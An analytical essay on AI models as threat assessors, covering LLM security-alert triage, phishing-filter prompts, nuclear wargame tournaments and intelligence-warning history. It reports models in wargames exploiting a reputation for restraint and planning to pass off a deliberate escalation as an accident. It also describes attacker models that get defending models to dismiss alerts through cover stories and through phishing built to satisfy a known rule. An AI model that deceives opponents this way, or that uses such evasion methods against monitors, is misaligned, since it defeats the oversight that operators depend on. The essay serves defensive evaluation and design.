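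Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, though he allows that this may not have been intentional. There is little evidence that the model planned it. In its private reasoning before the nuclear strike over the mineral deposits, it wrote that it was behind, that no turns remained and that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". In another game it chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and publicly signalled the same action, although Gemini could not see the signal until both had moved. GPT-5.2 may simply have held back until it had a strong reason to escalate. The danger for an assessor is the same, because a rival's past restraint can mislead even when the rival doesn't intend it to.

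Random accidents in the simulation made some of these attacks worse by raising a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks happened this way. It had chosen actions worth 950 and 725, and accidents raised each to 1,000. The larger action also brought more territory, so accidents may have affected the outcome of those two games.

Accidents also tested benign readings, because they meant that some alarming actions really were unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of games, and only the side that suffered it knew, so the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate attack. In its private notes, Claude sometimes planned to use its own accident as cover for a deliberate escalation, reasoning that the opponent would see both as part of the same pattern. An assessor that correctly judged the accident innocent could therefore still misjudge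 the escalation that followed.

One scenario shows the risk of reading an opponent as hostile. Its briefing warned each player that the opponent was about to launch a massive nuclear strike, perhaps within hours, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Playing against Gemini, Claude noted that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Gemini then de-escalated too, and Claude later won by escalating gradually. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini took the warning literally and launched an all-out nuclear attack by turn 4, the only time in the tournament that a model deliberately chose this action.

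### Small numbers and mixed causes

Twenty-one games are too few for firm conclusions about any one model. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's wins would have split this unevenly between the two kinds of game about 6 per cent of the time. Even that figure depends on the games being independent, and the same few opponents and scenarios recurred.

The games with and without deadlines also had different storylines. Those without deadlines were about keeping allies or about a rising power challenging an established one. Those with deadlines involved scarce minerals, a military standoff, an expected nuclear strike and an attempt to overthrow the player's government. In the last of these, players were told in the briefing that they had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the storylines. He thinks time pressure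 is the better explanation because GPT-5.2 changed in the same direction in all four deadline scenarios, but each of those scenarios also made losing more damaging.

The tournament's main limitation here is that nobody prompted GPT-5.2 to be restrained. Alpha's briefing encouraged alarm, describing Beta's leader as unpredictable and dangerously tolerant of risk. The results are therefore evidence about the model's default tendency toward restraint. A written instruction might produce steadier restraint, or restraint that gives way as easily. An operator who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have badly mispredicted its behaviour in games with one.

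### Repeated games and first moves

Earlier work points to similar habits in older models. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), which Payne wrote with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments where successful strategies spread. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and so did very badly against hostile opponents. Google's Gemini exploited players who kept cooperating and retaliated against those who defected. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible.

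The tournaments involved far more decisions than the nuclear games, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. But players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can see each other's past moves, so one that keeps cooperating with a known cheat has failed to respond to an obvious attack rather than mistaken it for something harmless. The result is evidence that some models can be too forgiving, but it provides little evidence about whether they would recognise a disguised threat.

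In Chupilkin's security-dilemma game, most pairs of agents fought in the first round, before either had a record of behaviour that could falsely reassure an assessor. Presuming innocence would have been wrong from the start there, whereas in Payne's games it became more dangerous over time, as a quiet record built up. The two sets of results also differ on how aggressive models are by default. Chupilkin's agents often struck first when attacking had the higher payoff in any single round, while two copies of GPT-5.2 held back for 40 turns under rules that rewarded escalation. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model will be consistently trusting or consistently suspicious across different crises.

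### Dismissed security alerts

Detection software produces far more security alerts than people can investigate, so companies already use language models to review them and dismiss those that look harmless. This serves a similar purpose to a benign-reading policy. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how many attacks this filtering removes along with the false alarms.

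He simulated a company of 200 people whose computers produced about 415,000 log entries a day. The simulation included 26 types of attack, such as stolen accounts and employees misusing their access, along with harmless activity that resembled them. Detection software combined suspicious entries into alerts. A language model received each alert with up to 25 of the entries behind it and some background on the people and machines involved. If the model judged the alert benign with at least 0.7 confidence, no analyst saw it.

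In a simulated two-day run, the software detected 39 of 73 attacks and raised 32.7 false alarms a day. Two of Google's models each reviewed the alerts, and both removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model, cut them to 2.7 a day but left 17 of the 39 detected attacks (44 per cent) without any alert. Gemini 4 cut them to 3.3 a day and left 12 attacks (31 per cent) without any alert. Because the software detected only 39 attacks in one run, the 44 and 31 per cent figures are each uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

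The models' decisions to keep or dismiss alerts imply a d′ of roughly 1.3 for flash-lite and 1.6 for Gemini 4, similar to the 1.5 in the worked example. Their criteria were about 0.7 and 0.5, so both were biased toward dismissal. The prompt included an instruction to treat everything in an alert as untrusted data, but no request for innocent explanations. An operator who added a benign-reading policy would have been pushing the models further toward dismissal.

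A later experiment shows how training can produce a leaning toward benign readings by accident. Canale trained a small open-weight model using rewards. If the model dismissed an alert, it gained 1 point for a false alarm and lost 1 point for an attack. If it referred the alert to an analyst, it gained nothing for a false alarm and half a point for an attack. If p is the probability of an attack, dismissing earns 1 − 2p points on average and referring earns p ÷ 2, so dismissing scores higher whenever p is below 40 per cent. An office would use the same threshold if it considered a miss only 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

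Before this training, the model wrongly dismissed 36 per cent of alerts about types of attack that it had not seen. Afterwards, it wrongly dismissed between 43 and 86 per cent in all six runs. Canale suggests that the reward probably caused the increase but could not confirm this. In a separate run, where the model had already seen every type of attack, the same kind of training reduced wrongful dismissals from 27 to 16 per cent. The reward may therefore do the most harm when an attack is unfamiliar, as surprise attacks often are.

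### Cover stories

Attackers control some of what a defender reads, such as the names of their own programs and the reasons they enter when requesting access. Canale tested how attackers could use this text, first by adding commands addressed directly to the model. The commands almost never worked. Flash-lite dismissed one attack because of them, and Gemini 4 dismissed none.

He then had another model play an attacker that could write text in those fields, see whether the defending model dismissed the alert, and try again. This attacker did much better by giving ordinary business reasons for its activity. Flash-lite had dismissed 19 of 46 attacks without added text. Of the other 27, it dismissed 22 per cent after one attempt and 56 per cent within eight, bringing the total to about 34 of 46. Gemini 4 was more resistant, dismissing 4 of 28 attacks without added text and another 4 after one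 attempt. Three more attempts led to no further dismissals.

These reasons did not help distinguish attackers from honest employees, who could have entered the same words. The models had instructions to distrust the text, but a plausible reason still made the surrounding activity look more normal. People have tried this outside the laboratory too. Anthropic's report on a 2025 espionage campaign describes attackers who presented their work to Claude as legitimate security testing.

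### A policy that limits what the model can dismiss

Canale also tested a fixed rule that let the model dismiss an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the software's own risk score was below 0.9. When he added this rule to flash-lite in the first experiment, attacks lost fell from 17 to 11, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. Against the attacker with the cover stories, the rule reduced the share of further attacks dismissed from 56 to 30 per cent for flash-lite and from 17 to 8 per cent for Gemini 4.

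He then built a complete system around the same idea. Rare and severe signs went straight to analysts, as did any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more, and the model saw only the rest. In three new simulations, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of what the model decided. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's decisions, and all of them reached analysts too, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. An attacker tried to hide seven attacks from this system with cover stories but failed each time.

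Zero losses in 25 cases is still compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11 per cent, and the model lost four attacks when Canale generated three more simulations after fixing the design. The limits on the model also could not make up for weaknesses in the detection software. The whole system found only 14 of 81 attacks of types that Canale had set aside while tuning the software's rules, compared with 113 of 128 attacks of familiar types.

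Better detection software made a larger difference than the limit on dismissals. Without the limit's confidence and risk requirements, the model would have lost four more of the 127 attacks. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37 per cent of attacks when it reviewed alerts from the simpler software and 67 per cent when the software linked related accounts and machines, with the same number of false alarms. The linked version raised several alerts for each attack. Gemini 4 dismissed 109 alerts that contained evidence of real attacks, but it kept at least one other alert for each of those attacks.

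### A rule that attackers could satisfy

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) studied instructions directly. Eleven models decided whether to open or block the link in each of the same 2,000 emails, under ten different prompts. Half the emails were phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing harmful software. Six of the prompts described the assistant's general attitude. The table gives averages over all the models.

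| What the prompt stressed | Phishing emails missed | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Productivity and safety | 30% | 30% |
| Trust in routine workplace messages | 37% | 32% |
| Helpfulness, without blocking too much | 40% | 36% |
| Nothing beyond the task | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency, without excessive checking | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, had the widest range, missing under 1 per cent of phishing emails with the security prompt and 97 per cent with the efficiency prompt. But with the security prompt it also blocked about 83 per cent of legitimate emails, so most of the range reflects a blocking threshold that moved from one extreme to the other.

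On average, the prompt that stressed trust in routine messages, the closest of the six to a benign-reading policy, produced more misses than the productivity-and-safety prompt and no fewer false alarms. The helpfulness prompt produced more of both than the productivity-and-safety prompt, and the efficiency prompt produced more of both than giving the model no attitude. In these tests, an operator who asked for benign readings could get more misses and more false alarms, whereas the threshold studies suggested that the extra misses would at least come with fewer false alarms. However, the differences in false alarms are small, the averages combine models that reacted very differently, and the prompts also varied in how they worded the request that came with each email.

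Litvak next tried to improve on the general prompts by giving the models a specific test. In ordinary phishing, the sender's address and the link usually belong to different domains, so he told the models to rely mainly on whether the two matched. This gave them a way to recognise harmless emails as well as harmful ones. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest detector under the general prompts, caught 93.7 per cent of phishing emails with this test and blocked only 3.8 per cent of legitimate ones.

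The benchmark also contained 73 phishing emails in which the two did match. With the rule, the models caught an average of 84.6 per cent of the ordinary attacks but only 43.1 per cent of these. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 98.7 to 30.1 per cent. Its false-alarm rate did not change, so its d′ fell from about 4.0 to 1.3, which is the effect of masking in the signal detection model. Without the rule, the models caught 81.2 per cent of the same 73 emails, so the rule had made them worse at recognising an attacker who knew about it.

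The models' explanations suggest that they let these emails through because they were following the rule. Of the explanations longer than a few words, 98 per cent were consistent with applying the rule as instructed, and about 10 per cent mentioned something else suspicious but dismissed it because the addresses matched. The prompt had said to rely "primarily" on the match, but the models relied on it almost exclusively. In the border exercise, an assessor told to give weight to official announcements could likewise notice the bridging equipment and dismiss it.

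Qwen 3 did almost as well on the matching emails, catching 94.5 per cent of them compared with 97.1 per cent of the others. Litvak thinks it kept checking other signs whatever the prompt said. If so, a model that follows instructions less strictly may be safer when an instruction contains a mistake, although an operator could not count on it to ignore the mistaken instruction.

Litvak tried to repair the rule with one sentence allowing the models to block an email with matching addresses if something else looked wrong. Ten of the 11 models then caught more of the 73 attacks with matching addresses, but the effect on false alarms varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 57.5 per cent of these attacks and blocked 2.8 per cent of legitimate emails, while Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95.9 per cent and blocked 67.6 per cent.

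Litvak also retested three models on ten matching emails that had got past all of them under the repaired rule, and each model let seven to nine through. He concludes that there is a limit to what prompts alone can do, since a model cannot tell from an email whether an unfamiliar company exists. The argument is sensible, but this test adds little to it because he chose emails that had already fooled the same models.

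The rule's low false-alarm rate also depended on the sample. The addresses matched in 98.4 per cent of the legitimate emails, but people at work often send links to other companies' services. On 100 legitimate emails without a match, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 per cent and another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, blocked 89 per cent. A ministry could similarly underestimate false alarms if it tested an assessor only on military exercises that followed the same pattern, and it would discover the error when a neighbour held an unusual exercise.

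### Differences from military warning

The cyber tests support one part of the argument about adversaries fairly directly. Models gave weight to innocent explanations that an attacker could easily invent, and a fixed rule for recognising harmless activity helped an attacker who satisfied it. A military assessor also reads announcements and cover stories written by a rival, and there is no obvious reason why the same models would be much better at discounting those. The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over to military assessment.

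Attacks were common in both sets of tests. Half of Litvak's emails were phishing, and Canale's two-day simulations contained about 49 attacks a day on a company of 200 people, which he says is far more than a real company would face. In Canale's first experiment, Gemini 4 removed fewer than four false alarms for every attack it lost. Suppose a model with the same error rates reviewed the warnings of the neutral assessor in the worked example, where 10 crises in 1,000 end in attack. It would remove about 200 of the 224 false alarms and lose 2.4 of the 7.7 attacks the assessor had caught, or one attack for every 84 false alarms. Error rates that look reckless in the simulation might therefore be acceptable when attacks are this rare. The calculation assumes that the model's errors are independent of the assessor's, which is doubtful if both read the same reports.

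The attackers in these tests also learned quickly. Canale's attacker saw a verdict after every attempt and could try eight times. A state without a copy of its neighbour's model would learn much more slowly. Defenders learn more slowly in military warning too. A company can examine last month's break-ins, find the alerts that its model dismissed and change the prompt. Litvak found the flaw in his rule and tested a correction on the same set of emails. A warning office may have no real attack to learn from before the one it needs to detect.

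Canale's best system relied on each attack setting off several alerts, some of which the attacker could not explain. A hacker needs a separate reason for each account and machine. An invasion also leaves many signs, but a government can explain most of them by announcing a single military exercise.

The biggest difference is in the stakes. A company that misses one phishing email can usually change some passwords, so it can reasonably judge its model by average error rates over thousands of emails, but those rates are a poor guide when a single miss could be an invasion. The nuclear games simulated the highest stakes, but the models faced no real consequences. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games, while no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Real leaders would probably be slower than these models to take advantage of a restrained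 opponent. The cyber tests may instead understate the danger, because their attackers used every trick as soon as they found it, whereas Axelrod's argument implies that a patient state would save its best deception for a crisis in which it had a great deal to gain.

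## Ways to cut false alarms without giving an attacker an opening

Operators who want fewer false alarms have alternatives to steering the assessor toward benign readings of a rival. Other changes to the assessor, or to how officials use it, could prevent some needless mobilisations and leave an attacker less to exploit. No published experiment appears to have tested these changes on military warning, so the evidence comes from the history of intelligence agencies and from cyber-defence.

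### Calming the response instead of the estimate

The simplest change is to apply the calming instruction only to the assessor's recommendations, leaving its estimate and warning unchanged. A rival that learned of this instruction would gain less from it, because the assessor would give the rival's cover story no extra credence.

Israel has tried a similar separation. In reforms that grew out of the late 1990s, Aman began to offer decision makers policy recommendations but kept them apart from its account of the enemy. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007) explains that intelligence officers have more influence when they work closely with decision makers, but need some distance to stay objective. The separation did not prevent the failure of 2023. *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025) reports that political leaders, commanders and the intelligence agencies all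 believed that Hamas was deterred. Keeping the estimate separate stops an operator's wish for calm from influencing it, but does not correct a mistake that everyone shares.

A language model may not keep its estimate of a threat separate from its advice on how to respond. In the code-review tests, the stated purpose of the task changed the models' verdicts on what the code contained. A model told to recommend nothing provocative could similarly lower its estimate to fit that advice. The operator can prevent this by running the model twice. The operator first asks for an estimate under neutral instructions, then gives that estimate to a second run along with the instruction to recommend nothing provocative.

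A rival could still exploit a slow response. GPT-5.2 lost one of Payne's games after correctly noting that its opponent probably saw restraint as weakness. If a government responds to every warning by first phoning the rival's general staff, an attacker gains the hours the call takes. But a minister who still sees the original estimate can overrule the advice.

### Reporting a probability

The assessor could also report the chance of attack instead of deciding when to warn, and officials would choose the probability at which they act. A single threshold can't suit every decision, since an air base commander might move aircraft into shelters at 2 per cent while the cabinet waits for 20 per cent before mobilising.

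Some officials have asked for this kind of reporting. In June 1973, four months before the October war, Henry Kissinger told William Colby, the incoming CIA director, that he wanted alternative interpretations and no "consensus language". Marchio found the request in declassified records (*Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, 2023).

The main difficulty is calibration. An assessor is well calibrated if, for example, attacks follow 2 per cent of the crises it rates at 2 per cent. This is very hard to check for rare events. To tell reliably whether the true figure is 2 or 4 per cent, an office would need the outcomes of almost 500 crises with that rating, which would take about 24 years at 20 crises a year. Language models may also be badly calibrated, since those in Laubrock's study often adjusted far too little or far too much to a stated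 base rate.

Poor calibration does less harm if an assessor still ranks crises correctly. Even if its estimates are all too low, its discernment is intact, and officials can give extra attention to the 5 per cent of crises with the highest estimates. But they can't weigh a stated probability against the harm from each kind of error, as the threshold formula requires. They would also need to know how stable the estimate is. Jensen and colleagues found that, on 24 per cent of their escalation prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Those were recommendations, but estimates could vary in the same way, so an operator should run the assessor several times and report the range.

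### Signs that no innocent explanation can cancel

Under a benign-reading policy, one good cover story can explain away many signs. An operator could limit this by listing a few signs that always produce a warning, whatever innocent explanation the assessor finds. Each should be something that an attack requires, that an exercise rarely includes, and that the attacker can't easily hide or postpone. Clearing one's own minefields, as Egypt did in 1973, is a good candidate. Canale's most successful cyber-defence system used a similar rule, sending rare and severe signs straight to human analysts.

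Suppose the steered assessor in the worked example raises an alarm whenever it sees any of five listed signs. Each sign has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a harmless crisis, and 60 per cent of attacks produce at least one. If the signs are independent of each other and of the rest of the evidence, the assessor's misses fall from 50 to 20 per cent, and its false alarms rise from 7 to 11 per cent. The neutral assessor did worse on both, at 23 per cent each. Against an attacker who masks everything except the listed signs, the steered assessor's misses fall from 77 to 31 per cent. These figures are too favourable, because the assessor would already have given the listed signs some weight.

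The list of signs has to be short. Increasing it from five signs to 20 raises the chance that at least one appears in a harmless crisis from 5 to 18 per cent, and the Soviet RYAN programme's list had 292 signs.

A list can also omit the sign that matters. Before October 2023, Israeli officers had listed activities that together would suggest a raid by the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) describes an officer who consulted this list after hearing that Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. Its key element concerned the Nukhba fighters, not the SIM cards.

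Officials can use a listed sign as grounds for a warning, but they should never treat the absence of listed signs as reassurance or as a reason to drop a warning. With Litvak's phishing rule, the models let through attacks that satisfied the rule even when they had noticed something else wrong. An attacker who obtained the list would learn which signs to avoid, but some would be hard to avoid without weakening the attack.

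### A second assessor that argues the hostile case

In 1974, Israel's military intelligence agency set up a unit to contradict the agency's assessments. The unit's formal name means "Department of Control", but English speakers usually call it the devil's advocate. According to Al Majalla, its nickname is an Aramaic phrase meaning that the opposite turned out to be true.

The unit survived for five decades, but its influence depended heavily on who was in charge. In a 2023 history of the unit, reviewed in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza found that it worked best when the head of Aman trusted its leader. Criticising analysts strained the unit's relations with them, which could exclude it from the discussions where assessments took shape. It was also far too small to read everything they read. Attempts to create similar units in Mossad and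 the domestic security service failed.

In September 2023 the unit did what its founders had intended. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the unit's head challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet, in notes to senior decision makers on 21 and 26 September and in two meetings. He thought Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority was recovering. This account comes partly from a letter he wrote after the attack, but he said the two notes had gone to decision makers throughout the army and government.

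Nobody acted on them. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* adds that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff by then. It recommends training all analysts to question assumptions rather than relying on lone individuals assigned to disagree. Shapira proposes that intelligence officers and commanders regularly examine the assumptions behind their plans. In 2022, for example, they could have asked what evidence supported the view that Hamas's attack plan was "imaginary".

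A deeper problem is that dissent can become routine. If a unit's job is to disagree, it is as likely to disagree before an exercise as before an attack, and the reader learns no more from its disagreement than from the red parrot in Zeira's story. Only its reasons can be informative, and someone has to read and judge them. Sternberg and his co-authors suggest judging the unit by whether it creates competition between interpretations rather than whether it turns out to be right. That standard is fair to a unit that has to dissent, but it doesn't measure whether the unit reduces misses.

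American officials anticipated some of this when Colby tried to create a devil's advocate after the 1973 war. Managers told his staff that the role was artificial and pushed people toward extreme positions. One asked what policymakers could do with a second opinion that nobody believed, besides worry about it. George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for national estimates, objected that majorities are only sometimes wrong. In February 1975 Colby received a compromise proposal to use devil's advocates mainly for papers that were controversial or unusually important, or that would do serious damage if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it. The threshold formula supports the proposal, since a challenge is most valuable when a miss would be most harmful.

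#### Challengers made from language models

An AI challenger avoids some of these problems because it can read as much as the main assessor does and has no career to protect. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a good test from cyber-defence. Language models investigated 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and decided which to dismiss. Each model had to search the company's records for evidence, without access to the correct answers.

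The models missed between 40 and 70 per cent of the attack alerts under five common ways of organising their reasoning. Asking a model to review its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. One such method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132. The models also tended to dismiss an alert when their searches found nothing, much as Israeli ministers were reassured by listening devices that were switched off.

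The researchers then built a system with separate roles. One part commits to a decision in writing, a second part that took no part in the first's reasoning challenges it, and a judge weighs both against the evidence. The judge needs more evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This system missed 3.1 per cent of attack alerts. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to human analysts, compared with at most 14 per cent for the other methods, but nearly all of the extra alerts were real attacks. The published scores imply about 12 false alarms from 1,022 harmless alerts.

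That result probably overstates what a challenger can do. Two kinds of alert about failed web requests accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a simple rule that flagged those two kinds would have caught 98 per cent of the attack alerts without a false alarm. The attacks were also recorded, so the attackers could not adapt. The comparison between methods is still useful because they all used the same model on the same alerts. The judge corrected 31 wrong decisions without reversing a right one, which suggests that copies of one model can catch some of each other's mistakes if they work separately.

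Models that check each other can't catch a mistake they all make. If an assessor missed half of all attacks and its challenger overlooked eight in ten of those, the pair would still miss 40 per cent of attacks. Using a model from another company may help, but not always. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models made significantly different choices, but none did in the scenarios about acquiring nuclear weapons.

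### Varying or hiding the threshold

The operator could also keep the threshold secret or change it at random from one crisis to the next, so that an attacker could not tell how much it has to hide.

A well-chosen fixed threshold works better than one that changes at random. In the earlier example, a masked attack was worthwhile only if the assessor's hit rate was below one third. An operator could use the steered threshold of 1.5 in about 60 per cent of crises, chosen at random, and the neutral one of 0.75 in the rest. The hit rate against masked attacks would then be just above one third, enough to deter the attacker, and the false-alarm rate would be 13 per cent. The fixed threshold of slightly under 1.18 from the same example deters the attacker equally well, even if the attacker knows it, with a false-alarm rate of 12 per cent. Because the ROC curve is bowed, switching between two points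 on it gives a worse result than staying at the right point between them.

Randomly varying the reporting threshold can still hinder an attacker that has a copy of the model. If the threshold is fixed, the attacker can rehearse different preparations until it finds some that reliably go unreported. With random variation, the attacker can be less sure that preparations that went unreported in rehearsal will also go unreported in the real attack.

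The drawback is that two crises with the same evidence could lead to a warning in one and none in the other, and officials who noticed would trust the assessor less. Jensen and colleagues raise a similar concern about models that change their recommendations between identical runs. An operator can limit the damage by choosing the threshold once for each crisis and always reporting the probability, so that only the warning varies.

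Secrecy is also unreliable because instructions leak. Cryptographers design ciphers assuming that the enemy knows the method and lacks only the key. Similarly, an operator should choose a range of thresholds that would be acceptable even if the rival knew the range, and hide only the value in use. A government that wants its restraint to reassure the rival could announce that it will respond calmly to exercises without revealing how it interprets them.

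### Cheap and reversible precautions

A government that doubts a warning can sometimes take steps short of mobilising, such as dispersing aircraft, cancelling leave or switching on sensors, while it waits for better evidence. In 1973 Israel's reinforcement of the Golan limited the harm from its mistaken assessment.

Precautions that do little harm are worth taking at a much lower chance of attack than mobilisation is. Suppose a needless mobilisation does 1 unit of harm, a missed attack does 58, and mobilising in time would prevent all 58. Mobilising is worthwhile if the chance of attack is above 1.7 per cent. Moving aircraft into shelters might do 0.05 units of harm and prevent a third of the damage from a surprise attack, which makes it worthwhile if the chance is above about 0.3 per cent. In the worked example, the chance of attack is 0.5 per cent even when the steered assessor has given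 no warning. The government should therefore shelter its aircraft in every such crisis, without waiting for the assessor to give a warning.

Precautions also reduce what an attacker can gain from surprise. If they halve that gain and the loss from a failed attack stays the same, an attack is worthwhile only when the hit rate is below one fifth, instead of one third. The steered assessor detects 23 per cent of masked attacks, so in this example the precautions make such an attack no longer worthwhile, without any change to the assessor's instructions.

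However, the rival may mistake the precautions for preparations to attack. According to a CIA report of 3 October 1973, which Marchio reprints in part, a Syrian officer said his country was "massing" troops because it feared an Israeli attack. Syria attacked three days later. Whether or not he believed it, his explanation was plausible because frightened states do mass troops. If a neighbour reinforces its border in response to an exercise, the rival must likewise judge whether the troops are there to defend or to attack, and a rival that wants war gains a pretext.

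A government can reduce this risk by choosing measures that protect its forces without helping them advance. Camouflage and sensors threaten nobody, but moving tanks to the border is much more ambiguous. Even dispersing aircraft may worry a rival, since a state planning to strike first would want to protect its planes from retaliation. The government can also explain the measures to the rival and set a date for ending them.

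Constant precautions also become expensive. Shapira cites an Israeli strategy paper's argument that timely warning spares a country from constant readiness and the drain on its resources. Cheap precautions can make up for some missed warnings, but a country that depends on reservists still needs a warning before it calls them up.

### A test that would measure the trade-off

To directly test an instruction to favor benign readings, researchers could write crises in matched sets of three that share a background and visible build-up. In one version the exercise ends peacefully, in another it becomes an attack, and in the third the attacker masks its preparations. Some evidence must differ between the versions, or no assessor could tell them apart, so the researchers could decide beforehand how often each sign appears in exercises, open attacks and masked attacks, then draw the signs at random.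 This would also let them calculate how well an ideal assessor could do.

Each model would assess every version under a neutral instruction and a benign one of similar length. It would first give a probability of attack, then decide whether to warn, and then recommend a response. The table shows the expected results if the instruction and the masking have exactly the effects assumed in the worked example.

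| Instruction | Attacks | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | unmasked | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Neutral | masked | 50% | 23% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Benign | unmasked | 50% | 7% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Benign | masked | 23% | 7% | 0.75 | 1.13 |

If d′ is lower under the benign instruction than under the neutral one for the same kind of attack, the instruction has reduced discernment as well as raised the threshold. Comparing c between masked and unmasked attacks is misleading, because c rises with masking even when the assessor's threshold stays the same. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and masking shifts that midpoint by bringing the curves closer together.

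The masked versions would show only how much masking helps an attacker. To measure how much knowing the instruction helps, one group of human or AI attackers should design its masking after reading the instruction, and another without seeing it. The difference between the two hit rates would directly measure exploitability.

The number of attack scenarios in a test greatly affects how precisely it measures the hit rate. With 100 scenarios, a measured hit rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way at the 95 per cent level. Reducing the margin to five points takes nearly 400 scenarios. If two instructions are compared on separate sets of 100 attacks, the margin on the difference is about 14 points.

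Testing both instructions on the same scenarios makes a change in the hit rate easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 100 attacks, the benign instruction causes a model to miss 12 that it had warned of and to catch two that it had missed. The hit rate has fallen by ten points, with a margin of error of about seven, so the fall is unlikely to be chance. Small changes in discernment (d′) are harder to detect. With 100 attacks and 100 harmless crises, the d′ of 1.5 under the benign instruction has a margin of about 0.45, which is larger than any loss that Cacioli found from a cautious prompt. About 500 of each would reduce the margin to 0.2.

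Asking a model about the same crisis many times does not replace testing it on more crises. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers, but these came from 151 scenarios, so the researchers rightly treated the scenario as the unit of analysis. Other parts of their method would suit a warning test well. Experts in international relations wrote the scenarios from scholarship on real crises, removed features that would identify a particular case, and had others review them. The researchers also varied the country names, and models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. A warning test should vary the rival's name too, because a model may be more inclined to suspect some countries than others.

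### Whether current benchmarks count missed attacks

The benchmark that Jensen and colleagues released in August 2026 does not measure missed attacks, because its scenarios have no correct answers. The researchers left out correct answers partly because experts disagree so strongly. The escalation questions ask a model to choose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. A model that overlooked an attack could therefore give the same answer as one that expected it but preferred to wait.

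The wargames run by Rivera and colleagues and by Elbaum and Panter have the same gap, because they scored only actions. Jensen and colleagues describe other studies that compare models with human experts, or measure how far answers change when someone rewords the prompt. These tests are useful for finding models that escalate or contradict themselves, but a model could do well on all of them and still fail to recognise an attack. There may be classified tests that are better than these.

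Payne's tournament comes closest to the full test, because the models forecast each opponent's next move before seeing it. Someone with the full records could choose a level of escalation, count every action above it as an attack and every forecast above it as a warning, and calculate a hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c for each model. This would give a first estimate of how often current models miss attacks in a crisis, without a new game. It would not replace the full test, because turns within a game are not independent and no model was told to presume good intentions.
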